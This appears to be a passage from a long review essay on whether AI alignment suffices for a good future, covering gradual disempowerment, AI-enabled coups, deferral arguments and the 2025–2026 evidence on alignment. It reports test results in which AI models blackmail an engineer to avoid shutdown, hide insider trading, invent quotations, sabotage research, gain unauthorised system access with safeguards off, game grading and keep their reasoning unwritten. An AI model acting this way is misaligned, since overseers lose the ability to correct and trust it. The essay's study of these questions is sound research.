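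Some of the less familiar challenges involve decisions that would be hard to reverse. A country with a temporary lead in technology could claim resources in space, much as Russia expanded its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The leading country might come to dominate others without attacking them. Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty that neither could ever leave, even if both came to regret it.

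MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. They cited an experiment in which short conversations with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But they worried that people who know how persuasive AI can be might stop listening to good arguments.

The question of what people might owe to digital minds is separate from alignment, which is about getting machines to do what people want. Bostrom gradually gave the subject more space. His 2017 slides didn't list it, but in 2018 he and his co-authors discussed minds with interests of their own as a problem of coordination between countries. In 2021 he and Carl Shulman wrote a book chapter on sharing the world with digital minds.

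The two concerns can also conflict. Companies may train AI to prefer servitude or to deny having feelings, whether or not it has them. Giving AI systems rights could reduce their incentive to deceive people, but it could also make a takeover easier. If digital minds could vote, those that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power. Carlsmith, who works on preventing loss of control over AI, fears that his work will contribute to forms of control that future generations may look back on with horror.

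### Different standards of success

The lists differ partly because their authors had different aims. The table sorts the lists' main conditions using the narrow sense of alignment, in which a system does what its makers or users intend.

| List | What counts as success | Serves alignment | Needed besides alignment | Needed only for a better than acceptable future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pillars | Nobody deploys an unaligned superhuman system | Alignment research, cautious deployment, coordination | – | – |
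| Conference paper, 2023 | A flourishing future that fulfils most of humanity's potential | Rules against unsafe systems | Protection from misuse and catastrophic conflict | Moral reflection, care for wild animals and digital minds |
| Essay, 2025 | People stay safe and keep a decent standard of living | Coordination between developers | A fair distribution of power, an economy that still supports people | – |
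| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A higher expected value for the future, with no pass mark | Preventing AI takeover, avoiding races that reward carelessness | Control of destructive technologies, limits on concentrated power and lock-in | Good rules for space and digital minds, better collective reasoning, good use of abundance |

The last column depends most on the reader's values. Someone who thinks the suffering of billions of digital minds would be a moral catastrophe will move that item one column to the left. Rules for space belong there too if the likely alternative is that one country takes everything. Better reasoning might help with every other item on the list.

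Only the "needed besides alignment" column contradicts the alignment-first view. Its strongest entries describe ways that a world full of obedient AI could still end in disaster. Authors have worked out two of these in some detail, one in which nearly everyone gradually loses influence without anyone intending it, and another in which a few people deliberately take power.

### Gradual disempowerment

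Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the slow version, which is close to Critch's earlier story about automated companies but extends it to culture and government. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, meaning how far something satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
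2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these systems can't function without human work.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread from one system to another, since a rich company can buy political influence and use it to become richer.
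6. People could eventually lose the ability to affect what happens to them, perhaps including the ability to stay alive.

The second step concerns the bargaining power people have because others need their work. Few notice how much this protects them, because no society has ever done without human workers. Even brutal governments have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

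In the American economy, wages and other payments for work make up about 60% of output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyer also has a job. If AI replaces workers, most people will lose their income by default. Companies would have strong reasons to replace them, because AI can work without rest and copy itself cheaply, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage. The expectation of being replaced could itself speed up the process, since few people will spend years training for a job that a machine is about to take.

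Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 6%. Workers as a group still receive 60, so they can live as well as before, but they have lost nine-tenths of their economic weight. This disempowerment is relative, and most official statistics would show a booming country. Now suppose that machines compete for land and energy until the things people need cost three times as much. The disempowerment is then absolute, because the same 60 buys only a third of what it used to and some people can no longer afford to live.

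Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual systems are "not sufficient" to prevent humanity's disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. But if every AI really did what its owner wanted, the owners would keep their influence. Everyone who owns little would lose out, which would be terrible, but not all of humanity would be disempowered. That would require a further condition, such as AI systems legally owning themselves, or acting too fast for their owners to follow while any owner who slowed them down lost to competitors. Christiano had argued against Critch that truly aligned systems would warn their owners about such an outcome. His objection applies here too, although a warning wouldn't help people who aren't owners.

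Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario feedback always makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe with little serious opposition. In reality, people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. The expectation of very powerful AI might likewise set off strikes, political movements or open conflict long before the AI was ready. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity".

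This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. However, Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise, and thought that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, only that more outcomes are possible than the scenario allows. Timing seems crucial. A general strike is powerful only while the economy depends on workers, so people would have to resist while most of them were still fairly comfortable.

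### Seizing power with loyal machines

AI could also let a ruler do without willing soldiers and officials, a danger Dafoe raised in 2018. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways this could happen and refer readers to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

The group that seizes power might already be in government. A president could replace soldiers, police and officials with machines that follow the president's orders, and then ignore the next election. The group might also be inside a company that supplies an automated army, where someone could insert hidden instructions that make the army obey that person. If industry were growing extremely fast, a leading company might build an army of its own. The new rulers could then stay in power by making many copies of a perfectly loyal system, which no dictator has been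 able to do with generals.

Better alignment can increase the danger of an AI-assisted coup, because a machine that reliably carries out its user's intentions is far more useful to people planning one than a machine with unpredictable goals. Alignment might still prevent the coup if the machine put the law or the public ahead of its user, but making a machine obedient doesn't settle whom it should obey.

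Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from a much more optimistic starting point. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) expects researchers to solve technical alignment, defined as building AI that follows the intent of its instructions and reports honestly on its reasoning and actions. Such a system doesn't have to love humanity or refuse harmful orders. Barak compares the situation to cryptography, where mathematicians have found excellent codes but computer security is still difficult because programmers make mistakes and even defining a secure system is hard.

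The essay names several people who protected the public by disobeying. Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance, and Mark Felt was the secret source who helped expose the Watergate scandal. Barak suggests that an AI version of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov would refuse to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments are unlikely to deploy machines that behave like any of them. Barak recommends keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and making government AI follow the constitution and other laws before any other instruction. The public could also have the right to read what officials ask the AI to do.

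These measures would work only if someone had the power and the will to enforce them, because a ruler who can rewrite the AI's instructions can also remove the clause about the constitution.

Barak thinks the world could cope with some bad or disobedient AI if most of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible people through faithful systems, and if society does enough work on defences to give defenders the advantage. He worries more about partial success at alignment than about complete failure, because a system that seems safe enough to sell might go badly wrong in rare cases that nobody discovers until it is widely used.

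Some measures against one of these dangers could make another worse, so progress on one condition for a good outcome can make another harder to meet. Spreading powerful AI among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, but it also increases the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. A strong central authority could restrain that competition, but it would also be an attractive target for a coup. Surveillance could catch people who are building a biological weapon, but, as Dafoe knew, a dictator could use it too.

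### What if obedience isn't necessary?

Most of the lists start from the assumption that aligned AI is necessary and add other conditions. A philosophical argument from 2023 contradicts that assumption. In this argument, alignment means *intent alignment*, as it did for Christiano. On this view, such AI would give its operators far too much power, which they could use to wage war or set up a permanent dictatorship. A dictator might also hand more and more decisions to the AI until it was in control after all.

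The argument uses Bostrom's distinction between a transition risk, which lasts only while the world is changing, and a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in a given state. Misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger almost disappears once people learn to align their systems and do so, whereas obedient AI is mainly a state risk, because someone could misuse it in any year. If the chance of misuse were 1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of it happening at least once would be 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. A benevolent first owner doesn't help for long, because owners change and power can corrupt them.

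Giving only elected leaders access to the AI wouldn't remove the danger either. An AI loyal to a leader would be like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules for using it. The proposed alternative is AI that is "unaligned" in the right way. It would help people and respect their rights, but resist any individual who tried to take it over. Society would look after it for generations, much as it does universities or a constitutional court.

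This is a serious objection to obedience as a final goal, but a weaker one against the idea that alignment in a broader sense is necessary, because such an AI would still need the right goals. Its author accepts that people who use the word more broadly could call the result successful alignment. The proposal also shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which wasn't supposed to obey its makers either. If the builders get the goals slightly wrong, a machine designed to resist takeover may also resist correction.

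Carlsmith also denies that people have to solve alignment to avoid failure, though for a different reason. In a 2025 essay, he says that people have *solved* the problem if they meet four conditions:

- they have avoided a loss of control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended;
- they have access to the main benefits of superintelligence;
- they have built superintelligent agents;
- they can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

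Two other approaches would also count as not failing. People could *avoid* the problem by not building such agents, and perhaps get most of the benefits from narrower systems or enhanced human minds. Or they could *handle* it by building the agents but using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematics.

His definition of a solution is deliberately modest, and he sets aside five stricter standards:

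| Stricter standard | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | The ability to go on safely to the most powerful AI possible |
| Fully competitive safety | The ability to do so while keeping up with even the most careless rivals |
| Permanent safety | No loss of control, ever |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for the first few decades or so |
| Complete alignment | AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection |

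One developer could therefore solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while another developer's rogue AI was already spreading. A totalitarian government could solve it and use the benefits for terrible purposes, because the definition requires only that *some* people have access to them. If people freely hand over power to AI, as they do in much of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he doesn't count that as a loss of control. He says that such a solution is "very much not enough" to rule out a later loss of control, and that a good future needs still more.

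Each standard he leaves out of the definition can become a separate item on somebody's list, so people who agree about the dangers can write lists of different lengths. Someone who uses his definition and fears dictatorship has to add preventing the misuse of power as a condition. Someone with the same fear who uses "alignment" to mean complete alignment doesn't need to add it, because a machine that helps a dictator isn't aligned in that sense.

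## Whether an aligned superintelligence could solve the other problems

According to the *deferral argument*, nobody should work on dictatorship, war or the mistreatment of digital minds yet, even if they are serious dangers, because a superintelligence would deal with them far better than people can. If this is right, alignment is the only problem worth preparing for now, since the others won't matter if alignment fails. Yudkowsky used a version of the argument in 2001, when he put friendly AI ahead of nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject it as part of the "all or nothing" view.

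The argument has three premises:

1. An aligned superintelligence would be better than people at law, ethics and diplomacy.
2. It would arrive before the other problems became irreversible.
3. The people in control of it would ask for its help and follow its advice.

Sometimes all three are true. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that having people expand the search for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do the searching, since the extra work would matter only for the few years before then. But they deny that most of the other problems are like this.

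### Whether the advice would be good

AI could help with diplomacy. Two governments may fail to reach a deal because one would have to reveal a military secret to get it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each could send an AI delegate, and that the delegates could share their governments' secrets with each other, report only the agreed terms and forget everything else.

It is less certain that an aligned superintelligence would solve ethical problems in time. A developer can reward an AI for writing a program that runs, but people don't agree on how to grade an answer to a moral question. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens therefore expects AI to become good at AI research before philosophy, so that superintelligence arrives while the philosophical questions are still open. A reader replied that very powerful AI would almost by definition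 be better at philosophy than people are now. This is probably true eventually, but it doesn't answer Dickens's worry that the skill at AI research will come first.

People would also have to recognise good moral advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people can check, and that this trust might then extend to more controversial subjects. That trust could be misplaced, because a system could be excellent at predicting elections and still have poor moral judgement.

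### Problems that arrive early and chances that disappear

The second premise is most plausible if AI jumps from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, because nobody would have much time to misuse the systems in between. If the transition takes several years, as in Davidson's model, people will spend those years with AI that can cause some of these problems but can't yet solve them. For example, AI may become persuasive enough to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to govern persuasive AI.

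Some problems that arise late are much easier to deal with early. Governments are now setting rules and norms on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones each country builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so rules written while the subject gets little attention may still be in force when companies start mining asteroids.

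Institutions also take time to act, even on good advice. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even if a superintelligence designed a vaccine in an afternoon, its approval might still have to wait for such a meeting. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and a politician who has never thought about digital minds can't come to understand the subject in a week.

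AI researchers can currently influence companies by choosing where to work, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for anyone who crosses certain lines.

Their most interesting example concerns what philosophers call a *veil of ignorance*, a situation in which people choose rules without knowing who will benefit from them. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and the winner will control everything, unless they agree in advance that the loser keeps 20%. Suppose also, for illustration, that each country values its share in proportion to the square root of that share, so going from nothing to 20% matters much more than going from 80% to everything. The table shows how much a country can expect to gain with and without the deal.

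| Country's chance of winning | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100% (it has already won) | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If the two countries are equally likely to win, both do better with the deal. Once one of them is more than about 81% sure of winning, it does better by refusing. So the chance to agree can disappear before anyone has built a superintelligence, and once someone has, the winner has no selfish reason to share.

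The calculation leaves out whether the winner would keep its promise. If nobody can enforce the deal, it makes little difference when the countries sign it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit compliance is very hard to guarantee, though they hope AI could help.

### Whether anyone would listen

Governments already often ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could consult impartial experts but tend to choose advisers who are loyal or whom they know personally. In 2025, American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. A government with the same habits and rules could make its most important decisions without consulting a superintelligence, even if one were available.

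An AI adviser might also tell leaders what they want to hear. One adviser could help a politician hold on to power, while another could refuse and give only advice that serves the public, and both might be aligned in the narrow sense.

People may ignore even honest advice. Dickens observes that nearly all moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. If a superintelligence advised a company that its digital workers were suffering and that it should pay them or switch them off, the company would have a strong financial reason to ignore the advice. The third premise therefore seems least reliable when acting on the right answer would be expensive for whoever controls the superintelligence.

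### Who controls the first systems

A coup is a good test of the deferral argument because it involves all three premises. Suppose that in 2029 a head of government uses fairly advanced AI to run the police and the army, and then cancels an election. In 2030, a superintelligence arrives that faithfully serves its operators. It could probably work out how to restore democracy, but its operators now answer to the ruler, who has no reason to ask it how.

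MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to come before that of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than gain power from nothing. In this example, the first premise holds, since the superintelligence would give excellent advice, but the other two premises do not, so the argument fails.

A defender of deferral can answer that superintelligence might arrive within weeks, too soon for anybody to organise a coup with weaker AI. That would prevent such a coup, but it would leave control with whoever was running the project and the country when superintelligence arrived. Electing a government or appointing a new chief executive takes months or years, so people would have had to choose those leaders before they knew how much depended on the choice.

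A more ambitious answer is to build a superintelligence that serves everybody, perhaps through something like coherent extrapolated volition, so that it would protect the election without being asked. The builders would have to choose that goal before the ruler took over, and make it hard to change. As a smaller example of the same problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI that must obey both the president and the constitution should do when an order might be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses.

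Some safety researchers think deciding what to align AI with is secondary, because the answer is useless until someone can align a superintelligence at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the choice depends on the technical work but still think it matters a lot. The coup example supports their view, since better alignment would only help the ruler.

They also propose measures that don't depend on the AI's goals, such as spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies. A superintelligence could suggest this later, but by then one government might own all the data centres and chip factories.

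### A pause instead of more research

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start preparing now. Dickens agrees that the other problems are real but doubts that research can solve them in time. Dickens calls them *post-alignment problems* and lists eight, including misuse, mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. Some resemble questions on which philosophers have made little progress in 300 years, so Dickens doesn't expect much progress in the next ten. Failing to solve even one of these problems could be catastrophic, and most research addresses only one.

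If each of the eight problems had an independent 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all of them would be about 17%. Solving one completely would raise this only to 21%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Dickens prefers measures that would help with every problem at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse plausibly reply that success on different problems should be correlated. A society that uses AI to reason better is less likely to mishandle any of them, and one that gets the most important decisions right can correct its other mistakes later. Humanity may therefore not need to fully solve all eight problems before superintelligence arrives.

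Dickens considers four ways to improve the odds on everything:

- study which research would help with several of the problems together;
- pause the development of the most advanced AI;
- build AI at roughly the human level, use it to work on the problems, and then perhaps pause;
- try to make a future superintelligence more likely to solve them.

Dickens favours a pause but is unsure whether it is achievable or would help. AI companies work on alignment because they care about it, but Dickens thinks they mostly ignore the other problems, apart from a weak effort by Anthropic on some of them. On the other hand, most people don't care much about AI welfare or wild animals either. An aligned superintelligence might do better on those subjects than people would, even if nobody told it to work on them. A 2026 follow-up, *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*, argues that a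 pause is difficult but easier than solving every problem in a short time.

One commenter on the follow-up also wanted to prepare for a pause or slowdown, but preferred to use it when AI could considerably speed up work on these problems. In this modest version of the deferral argument, people leave the problems to AI that is clever enough to help but too weak to take over. This seems the most attractive plan in theory, but it requires companies to stop just when their systems have become extremely useful, which is when a race would make stopping hardest.

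MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the fastest period of change, and suggest safety tests and a secure lead for a cautious country. But they also suggest speeding up some AI research now, which is almost the opposite of a pause. Fewer easy improvements would then remain when AI takes over the research, so the research would accelerate less sharply. This could give people more time with helpful AI before the worst dangers arrive. It would also bring forward the date by which alignment has to work, so it's a bad idea if alignment is going badly.

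### The argument over how hard alignment is

Most work on the other problems is useful only if alignment succeeds, so that work would be nine times as valuable with a 90% chance of success as with a 10% chance. In late 2025, people who had followed the same experiments disagreed about which figure was closer to the truth.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argued that current training methods would probably be enough to make AI follow its developers' intentions. One piece of evidence was an experiment in which an AI stock trader received an illegal tip, traded on it and hid what it had done. The post interpreted this as the AI guessing what its boss wanted, because the rate of such behaviour was close to 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and close to 100% when they encouraged it. In another experiment, a model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5% when researchers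 trained it against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. According to the post, nobody had seen a model plan to take over the world in the reasoning that models often write out before they answer.

The post then discussed other problems, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and preventing anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever". Its author had become more optimistic about alignment, which led to something like the view that success depends on several conditions.

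Commenters doubted that the models were so honest. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones, then received more inventions after pressing it for real quotations. Several people repeated the test. In one attempt, the model couldn't read the scan, found the text elsewhere online and gave genuine quotations without mentioning the problem. Some called the original failure an honest error, but the first commenter found it suspicious that the inventions were exactly what a user would have liked to see. Barak of OpenAI joined the discussion and agreed that developers still had work to do to make models report truthfully what they had done.

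Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, accepted much of the optimists' evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he would probably trust the idealised values of one older Claude model over those of a typical human. But researchers can still read and correct what today's models do, and they will lose that ability when a model's work becomes too complicated for them to judge.

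Hubinger had listed three ways that training might produce a misaligned system in early 2024, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict huge amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5%, since models trained this way have remained predictors |
| Rewards that bring out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in cases that were easy to detect |
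| Rewards for success at long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly tested yet, and still the most worrying |

A weak model with a bad character may give itself away by behaving like a science fiction villain, while a stronger one might hide its character because it thinks a real misaligned superintelligence would. Training on long tasks could be worse. Training an AI to run a business for years would reward it for gathering money and influence, and might give it long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to fake good behaviour so that training didn't change those goals.

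Hubinger expects developers to fix visible bad behaviour if that is the only problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objected that governments and companies could fail even in this easy case unless they take the risk of extinction more seriously. This repeats claim (a), that politics decides whether alignment gets done.

### The evidence from 2026

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over to situations that a model wasn't trained on. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained older Claude models on different material and measured how often the models blackmailed somebody, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime.

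Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1%. They then got the same result from a set of conversations 28 times smaller, in which a *user* had an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This is encouraging because the model had practised giving advice and then behaved better when it had to act. It also did better on a wider set of tests than the models trained on close copies of the original scenarios.

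In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on which documents they were trained on first.

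OpenAI got a less hopeful result from a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI, and the two scored about the same on realistic tests. The documents and later training differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success depends on details nobody fully understands. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that the approach may not work at higher levels of ability, because a model that plays a kind character may no longer resemble a kind person after a huge amount of training on getting correct answers.

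Kutasov and colleagues also said that their tests couldn't rule out a catastrophic action, and that aligning a superintelligence was still an unsolved problem. Anthropic had used these techniques on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5, but they don't seem to have been enough. In July 2026, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

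Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases in October, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company said these had minimal effects. They are still some evidence against the view that models simply do what developers intend, though none looks like an attempt to take over the world.

The optimists' argument from written reasoning has also weakened. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now concentrates on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey also reports that alignment training often generalises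 poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in their most obvious method, so their better results may be the exception.

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, alignment deserves most of the available effort. But three years is also very little time for treaties and new institutions, so anyone who thinks those are necessary would have to start on them now too.

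### What can wait

Alignment researchers have also proposed leaving the hardest alignment research to AI. Hubinger calls this a very good plan but gives reasons not to rely on it. People will probably still have to do much of the work when the hard problems appear, they must first align the AI that helps them, they need to know what to ask it for, and a race may leave too little time at the end. Most of these reasons apply equally to law and diplomacy, so someone who accepts them for alignment should also hesitate to leave all the other problems to a later AI.

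How safely people can defer the other problems depends on the problem:

| Problem | Can it wait for an aligned superintelligence? | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new medicines | Mostly | AI will soon do the work much faster |
| Dangers from nanotechnology | Mostly, though a few people should study them now | Helpful AI arrives before the technology does |
| Settling other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree not to launch anything | The agreement holds until they have good advice |
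| Treatment of digital minds | Partly | Early laws are easy to change, and owners will follow advice that costs them money |
| Sharing power between rival countries | No, unless the winner is generous | – |
| Preventing a coup | No, unless superintelligence comes almost at once and already serves the public | – |

Anyone defending deferral for the last two rows would have to show that AI able to stop a person from seizing power will arrive very soon after AI able to help them do it, and that its owners will let it be used that way. People who want to prepare now have to name measures that would still work after superintelligence arrives, since a treaty signed in 2027 achieves little if the winner can abandon it in 2030. Supporters of a pause need to show that it could last long enough to be useful, and that people would use the time to work on problems they now ignore.

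Optimists about alignment need evidence that good behaviour lasts when a model can detect that it isn't being tested and doesn't reveal its reasoning. Pessimists should say what would change their minds, because nobody can yet check the cases they fear most. One possible test is to deliberately build models with hidden flaws, a kind of research that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares to studying fruit flies. Pessimists would have a good reason to worry less if teams that weren't told what the flaws were could reliably find and remove them, even as the models became more capable.

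## New arguments, new people or events: the evidence on why views changed

Lists of what has to go right with AI grew from one item in 2001 to ten in MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper. The growth doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because different people wrote the early and late lists.

In January 2019, Richard Ngo wondered why views had changed, after a conference where people's reasons for caring about AI safety were more varied than he had expected. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* describes at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others. In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested that the shift might have come from new people with their own views, early proponents changing their minds, or a change of emphasis.

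He didn't list events, but they belong here too. The Go program AlphaGo in 2016, ChatGPT in 2022 and open competition between AI companies each gave everybody new evidence at the same time.

Ngo was trying to explain changes within alignment research. He thought researchers had become more worried about giving a system the intended goal, and less focused on AI that rewrites itself. He also thought they were more interested in aligning the kind of AI that companies already build, and more sceptical of theoretical arguments that advanced AI would pursue its goals without limit. Someone could change their mind on all four points and still think success depends on alignment alone. His explanations could also apply to the larger change, from one condition for success to several, but showing that would take separate evidence.

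### How new the newer arguments were

Wei Dai thought that early writers had already seen many of the problems that Ngo considered recent. Dai pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, which was meant to correct for human error, and to Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would have replaced the dangers of the physical world with safer rules. Dai added that the early interest in a singleton, a world with one power at the top, came partly from expecting a sudden intelligence explosion and partly from some people's fear, which Dai shared, that a world of many competing AIs might end badly whatever anyone did.

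The early writings mostly support Dai. Yudkowsky worried in 2001 that one of many independent AIs would eventually attack the rest, and Shulman was writing about arms races by 2009. But Yudkowsky's answer to the danger of competition was one friendly superintelligence, while Dafoe and Critch later responded to much the same danger by arguing for building institutions and learning to cooperate. This change makes sense if people had come to doubt that one system would pull far ahead of the rest, because Yudkowsky's answer relied on one doing so.

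Emphasis changed as well. In 2017, a contributor to an effective altruist forum complained that nearly all the research and public attention went to a single superintelligence. At the time, *Superintelligence* had 319 Amazon reviews, while Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, about an economy of many competing artificial minds, had 30. Dai had a similar experience. Dai had argued from the early days that a good future depends on getting difficult philosophical questions right, but "apparently not very successfully", since the argument wasn't on Ngo's list in that form.

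Carlsmith thought one argument had stayed constant for him and for various people he knew: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if they had bad objectives they might have reason to disempower humanity. He never regarded a sudden takeoff as essential to it. Ngo later moved closer to this position. In a note added to his post, he wrote that he now saw three of the six arguments and part of another as facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument.

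Carlsmith is probably right that this argument survived, but people may also have added others to it. A person could find the case for misalignment as convincing as ever and also start to worry about dictatorship.

A commenter on Adamczewski's 2019 post suggested another possibility, that the AI safety community had come to include people it used to leave out. There must have been people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI, the commenter argued, but nobody counted them as part of the community. The commenter thought that by 2019 more of these people were "inside the fence", with opinions they already held.

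It isn't obvious who should count as part of the AI safety field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations tend to talk. It would include someone who studies biased hiring software, for example. If enough such people were counted, the field's average opinion about superintelligence would change even though nobody had changed their mind.

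### Whether changing reasons are a bad sign

Ngo warned in his post that if a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, its members may be rationalising a belief they want to keep. Garfinkel had made a similar point about "justification drift". Dai thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had held many of the supposedly new reasons from the start. Ngo apologised and said he had meant the field as a whole.

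They then discussed how much to conclude from the changes. Ngo thought new people and changed minds were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that any field would have some of both, even if its subject was important. Ngo said he had found *more* change than he expected, which might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Dai agreed that this made sense, and their disagreement turned out to be mostly about wording.

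Ngo also gave a reason, which he credited to Beth Barnes, for not worrying too much. If there had been a movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one, its members would probably have had many different reasons. Some of those reasons would look silly today, but the members would have been right to worry about the weapons.

A new argument seems most suspicious when people adopt it immediately after giving up another argument for the same conclusion. The best example in this field is the argument that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. Many people came to doubt this, and soon there were scenarios in which gradual progress also led to disaster. The arguments about misuse and war are less suspicious, because people added them without having to replace anything.

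The practical conclusion has also changed a great deal. The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, went from wanting somebody to build a friendly superintelligence to wanting nobody to build one for a long time. Only the view that advanced AI deserves much more attention has stayed the same. That view is so vague that people could keep it through almost any change in their reasons, which makes motivated reasoning easier to fall into and harder to detect.

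Another problem is that people who stay in a field have already accepted its early arguments. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes Philip Trammell's illustration of this. Suppose 1,000 people listen to three rounds of arguments, and half the listeners leave unconvinced after each round. The remaining 125 know the arguments best and all agree with them, although 875 of the original 1,000 left unconvinced. Those who left may each have rejected a different step, so nearly everyone who remains thinks any particular sceptic has made an obvious mistake.

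Noosphere89 concluded that agreement among the best-informed people is only limited evidence. But one reader had found the critics' replies informative. This reader had looked at published objections to AI risk over about four years and decided that many of the critics, including Hanson, didn't seem to understand the main points.

This kind of filter could also change a field's opinions without new arguments persuading anyone in it. In 2005, someone who found the story of the first superintelligence far-fetched had little reason to join the field. By 2019, the same person could join to work on export controls or military AI without ever accepting that story.

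### Authors who published in several periods

One way to separate changed minds from new people is to follow individuals.

| Author | Earlier view | Later view | Reason for the later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2014: mainly the control of one machine, with races and competition as complications | 2017–2021: governance as a task of its own, then the interests of digital minds | Added new subjects without rejecting the old argument |
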